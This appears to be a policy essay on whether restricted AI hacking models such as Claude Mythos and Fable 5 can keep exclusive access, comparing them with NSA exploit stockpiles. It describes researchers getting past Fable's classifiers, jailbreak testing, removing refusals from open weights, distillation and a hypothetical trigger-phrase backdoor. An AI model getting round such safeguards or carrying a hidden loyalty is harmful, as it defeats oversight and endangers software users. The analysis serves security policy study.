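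AI also seems to be finding the kinds of flaws that attackers value. Google found that vulnerabilities discovered by AI are more likely than others to allow remote code execution (Kovacs, 2026, *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*). Such a flaw lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer over a network, as EternalBlue did. Google has also reported that criminals used AI to develop a zero-day. One case is little evidence of how common this is, but it does show that some people who use AI to look for flaws will not report them.

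Defenders' work may be the more immediate problem for an intelligence agency. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how faster discovery could reduce the pool of usable flaws. This also weakens the case for secrecy, because a flaw that the software's maker is likely to find within months has less intelligence value to weigh against the risk of leaving it open in the meantime.

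Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the flood of vulnerabilities from AI demands changes to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Daniel's 2014 list of questions for officials included how likely someone else is to discover a flaw. An answer based on 2017 rediscovery rates is now unreliable, and one from early 2026 may be too, because it predates Mythos. A sensible rule would be to review the whole stockpile whenever a much stronger model appears.

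### How far other models trail

A developer that restricts a powerful AI model faces a form of rediscovery, because a competitor can build a model with the same capabilities. This seemed to take only a week in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Anthropic announced Mythos. OpenAI also restricted its model, which was built for cybersecurity, to chosen users. In May, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, OpenAI followed with Daybreak, a security programme with more than 20 partner companies.

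OpenAI's announcement came a week after Anthropic's, but OpenAI must have begun the work much earlier, so the gap does not show how long it took to catch up. Two models sold for the same purpose may also differ a good deal in ability. Still, Anthropic plainly could not decide alone who would have access to advanced AI for cybersecurity, because restricting such tools now depended on at least two companies, each with its own list of trusted users.

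Open-weight models matter more to the loss of exclusive access than closed models do, because anyone can download their weights, and their developers cannot choose who uses them or withdraw them later. Researchers usually express how far open-weight models trail closed ones in months. A six-month lag means the best open-weight model now scores about as well as the best closed model did six months ago.

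The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on 285 hacking puzzles and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, as an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* reported. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. These estimates use different tests, so the drop from eight months to three does not show that the gap is closing that fast. The general figure also shouldn't be applied to hacking, where the estimated lag is about twice as long.

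Even eight months is short compared with the 6.9-year average life of the exploits in RAND's collection. The loss is also broader, because an equally capable model lets others look for flaws in any software, while rediscovering a flaw gives them one way into one product.

A steady lag still gives the leading developers an advantage. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the ability of AI systems to carry out cyber tasks on their own was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a lead of six to seven months would make the best closed models two to three times as capable as their rivals by the institute's measure. But because rivals keep improving, any particular ability that only the leaders have today, such as finding a certain kind of flaw, would still reach everyone within months.

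These estimates come from benchmarks, which are an imperfect measure of what people can do with a model. A hacking puzzle has a known solution and no one defending the system, while a real attacker may have to search millions of lines of code, avoid detection and combine several flaws. Some puzzles and their solutions are also on the internet, so a model may have seen them in training. An open-weight model can therefore score close to the leaders and still be much less useful in a real attack.

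The practical gap can also be smaller than the gap in scores. A skilled hacker may get good results from a weaker model by telling it where to look, and a government can run it thousands of times. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on hacking tasks or remove its refusals, so a test of the released version may understate what users will eventually be able to do with the model.

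## Restricted AI models and the argument from NOBUS

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic held back one of its Claude models because it was too good at hacking. By the end of June, outsiders had reportedly used the model, and the NSA had reportedly used it for offensive operations. Anthropic had also released a version with safeguards to the public, and the US government had tried to bar foreigners from using it.

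### From Mythos to Fable

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Bruce Schneier and David Lie write in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Mythos also turned vulnerabilities it had found in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model managed two.

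Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

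A few outsiders apparently had access to Mythos on the day it was announced and were still using it regularly two weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which cited an unnamed person and documents its reporters had seen. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported that the group was not using the model for cybersecurity and that Anthropic said it was investigating. David Lindner, a security executive, argued in Fortune (2026) that America's adversaries probably had access too, though he was not reporting a known breach.

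In April, two sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the NSA also had Mythos, even though its parent, the Defense Department, had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Axios could not establish what the agency was doing with the model. The *Financial Times* later reported that the NSA was using it for offensive operations and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations, but they expected the model to help the agency get into networks in countries such as China and Iran.

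If these reports are right, the old conflict between the NSA's two jobs now exists among one company's customers. Apple or Microsoft could use Mythos to find and repair a flaw that the NSA had found with the same model and was using to spy.

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had earlier considered existing safeguards inadequate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use, but has different safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor requests to Fable and pass those about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal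 jailbreak, a technique that switches off all the safeguards, and did not find one. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

### The order against foreign users

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

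This was a more literal "nobody but us" than Glasswing, because it sorted users by nationality. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

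Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and its account leaves out the government's case. An official who hears that a new model's safeguards have failed cannot know within a day how far the failure goes. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the order kept foreigners from something they already had. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

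### The premises

The argument that developers and governments are repeating the NSA's mistake can be set out in five steps:

1. Some plans for a powerful AI capability are safe only if nobody outside a trusted group gets it for as long as the plan requires.
2. The reasons for expecting this are the ones the NSA relied on: secrecy, control of a key, scarce resources and a privileged position.
3. Exclusive access on those grounds has failed through rediscovery, theft, copying and takeover, and the losers sometimes took years to notice.
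4. Each of these failures has a counterpart in AI that is at least as likely and as fast.
5. Developers and governments should therefore expect to lose exclusive access, and a plan that is safe only while they keep it is a bad plan.

Ben Buchanan, who wrote the 2017 paper on NOBUS and now advises Anthropic, comes close to this argument in *Mythos and National Power*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview from soon after the announcement. He compares Glasswing to the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process. He thinks Anthropic was one of the first private companies to attempt its own version of that process, "almost multinational" in scope, and he expects other developers to catch up, but he does not call Glasswing a case of NOBUS.

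Schneier, a critic of the NSA's practice for more than a decade, doesn't use the term for Mythos either, but he and Lie take much the same view of exclusivity, seeing "no reason to believe that Mythos Preview is unique". They also object that a private company is deciding which infrastructure gets defended first, while the people who depend on the rest have no say. The government's process at least gives civilian departments a seat on the board, though the government publishes much less about its results than Anthropic does.

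### How exclusive access to a model can fail

An equally capable rival model undermines exclusive access to a restricted one, much as rediscovery undermines exclusive access to a vulnerability. OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, so a generally available rival matters more. Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, in Schneier on Security, reported that by mid-May, little more than five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, comparable to Mythos in capability. Models that are comparable on the institute's tests may still differ on a hard target, so the result does not prove that Anthropic had lost its whole lead.

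Rediscovery of individual flaws also continues. The security company VulnCheck found several vulnerabilities in Anthropic's public ledger that seemed to have been fixed before Anthropic reported them. In one case, two defenders found the same flaw in OpenSSL. Aisle, the company that had reproduced some of the Mythos findings with smaller models, found it and supplied the fix well before Anthropic reported it.

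Someone who steals a model's weights can run it indefinitely on their own machines, without classifiers or monitoring, while someone who gets into an account can use the model only until the developer notices. The outsiders in Bloomberg's report had the more limited account access, and nothing in the report suggests that they copied the weights.

Even so, Mythos reportedly had unauthorised users within a day, whereas the NSA kept EternalBlue secret for about five years before thieves published it. Each additional organisation with access to Mythos is another through which unauthorised users could get in, and by June Anthropic planned to raise the number of organisations to 150, in 15 countries.

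The hacking group Buckeye probably copied NSA tools from an attack it had observed. A model is exposed in a similar way because it has to answer its users. A rival can send it many questions and train another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this to Claude in order to train competing models in authoritarian countries, and some of Fable's classifiers are meant to detect distillation.

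Distillation produces an imitation, which may be weaker than the original model. It also takes far more material than Buckeye needed, which gives the developer a chance to notice. The patches that come out of Glasswing also leak information. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official interviewed alongside Buchanan, warned that attackers may work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. They can then attack anyone who has not installed the patch, and many people had not installed the available patch when WannaCry spread.

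An intruder took over a backdoor in Juniper's firewalls by replacing one constant. The AI counterpart would be a hidden loyalty, a tendency deliberately trained into a model to serve one party secretly, perhaps only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Its creators might think it safe because only they knew the phrase, but anyone who learned the phrase could use it, and an intruder who could retrain the model could replace it with another. Ordinary users would see no change in behaviour, just as Juniper's customers saw none. This part of the comparison is hypothetical, since none of the events of 2026 described here involved a hidden loyalty.

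Privileged modes already exist. Mythos 5 is in effect Fable 5 with some of the classifiers lifted for approved customers. An intruder who could add a name to the approved list would get Mythos 5 without finding a jailbreak. Serving approved customers is a much better reason for a privileged mode than the one behind Juniper's generator, but the security of the arrangement depends on whoever controls the list.

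### A model can be switched off

Defenders of restricted release can reply that a hosted model, one that stays on its developer's computers, is easier to control than an exploit. Nobody could take back EternalBlue once the Shadow Brokers had published it, but Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day the government told it to. Anthropic also keeps records of all use of these models for 30 days to look for misuse spread over many requests.

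This difference makes the fourth premise too strong for stolen accounts. It does not help with stolen weights or with a copy trained on the model's answers. A developer also cannot take back what a user has already learned, so an attacker who writes an exploit with Mythos still has it after losing the account.

Monitoring a model is also harder than withdrawing it. If Bloomberg's account is right, the unauthorised group kept its access for two weeks. A request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or from a thief, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. Switching a model off also disrupts its users. The June order interrupted a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, which is a strong reason to avoid switching a model off on suspicion alone.

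### Scarce computing power

A frontier AI model may come closer than EternalBlue did to passing Michael Hayden's strict test, because a rival who knows how to build one still needs the computers to do it. Buchanan says that Mythos by all accounts needed a huge amount of computing power, and that American export controls on chips will limit who can build its equal "for a while", though he doesn't know how long.

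The scarcity of computing power keeps out criminals and most governments, but not the few companies and states that can afford the computers, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. The argument from scarcity is also stronger for training a model than for running one. The weights store the result of a very large computation that has to be done only once, much like the precomputed results for a prime in the attack on Diffie-Hellman key exchange. A thief who takes the weights does not have to repeat that computation.

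Running a model gets cheaper as well. Once Glasswing participants had used up their free credits, Anthropic charged them $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million received. Two months later it charged $10 and $50 for Mythos 5, a model at least comparable to Mythos Preview. Schneier suspected that Anthropic had held back Mythos partly because it could not afford to serve everyone, and so was making "a virtue out of necessity". The price cut is consistent with his suspicion, but Anthropic attributes the general release to better safeguards, and both explanations may be true.

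### A head start and what defenders did with it

A better defence against the argument is that Glasswing never depended on lasting exclusivity. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start", and the original announcement predicted that others would soon have the same capabilities. Anthropic said it wanted enough time for repairs, whereas the NSA wanted years of exclusive use, so the first premise does not apply to Glasswing.

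The value of a head start depends on how defenders use it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to maintainers of open-source software and knew of 97 that had been patched, according to totals quoted in a post on the security project Openwall (2026). Five months into Anthropic's project, VulnCheck counted 202 vulnerabilities marked as fixed in the project's ledger and another 2,096 reported without a confirmed fix. By these counts, the share of reported flaws with a known fix rose from about 6% to 9%, but the backlog grew because Anthropic reported about 700 more flaws while the number known to be fixed rose by 105.

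VulnCheck's count misses many fixes. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and fixed them, which exceeds VulnCheck's entire total. Anthropic has also reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, contained over five times the usual number of patches. Large companies with paid security staff have evidently made good use of the time, but the volunteers and small teams who maintain much open-source software have fallen far behind.

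The test Sulmeyer proposed in the spring was whether, within six months, the partners would patch "10,000 or however many" serious flaws and make life harder for intruders. The public figures are far below 10,000, though nobody outside the companies can count the flaws they fixed in their own products.

The backlog also creates an unintended danger. VulnCheck reported that Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which only 2,736 had reached the ledger. Anthropic says that people must check each finding before it goes to a maintainer, and that this is the slowest step. Some of the remaining 23,000 or so are surely false alarms, and Schneier and Lie complained that Anthropic had not published its false-alarm rate. But any real ones are serious flaws that Anthropic knows about and that the people who could repair them do not. The NSA stockpiled flaws because it wanted to use them, and Anthropic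 has accumulated something similar for lack of reviewers, but either collection would be useful to a thief.

### The opposite risk

Even if exclusive access is unreliable, hardly any of the critics discussed here would say that Anthropic should have released Mythos to everyone at once. Buchanan thinks an unrestricted release would clearly have favoured attackers. Schneier expects AI to help defenders more in the long run, but believes that finding and exploiting a flaw is currently easier than finding and fixing it. Many systems never get patches, and some cannot take them. In the short term, giving both sides the same model would probably have led to more successful attacks.

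The comparison with the NSA fails here because a developer cannot neutralize a model's general ability to hack by disclosing it. When the agency decides that a flaw is too dangerous to keep secret, it can tell the software's maker, and the repair removes the flaw for everyone. A developer can report the flaws that its model finds, but releasing the model itself would give others the ability to hack.

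Schneier and Lie propose a middle course of independent audits, published error rates, and funded access for academics and specialists. They point out that Mythos is probably weakest on software unlike its training data, such as the programs in medical devices and industrial machinery. A specialist in one of those fields could make up for that weakness, whether to repair the software or to attack it. Glasswing's members, however, were mostly large companies that make other products. In October Anthropic moved in this direction by opening three tiers of access to security professionals, who apply for the level their work requires. More of the neglected software may get attention as a result, but Anthropic also has to monitor more accounts.
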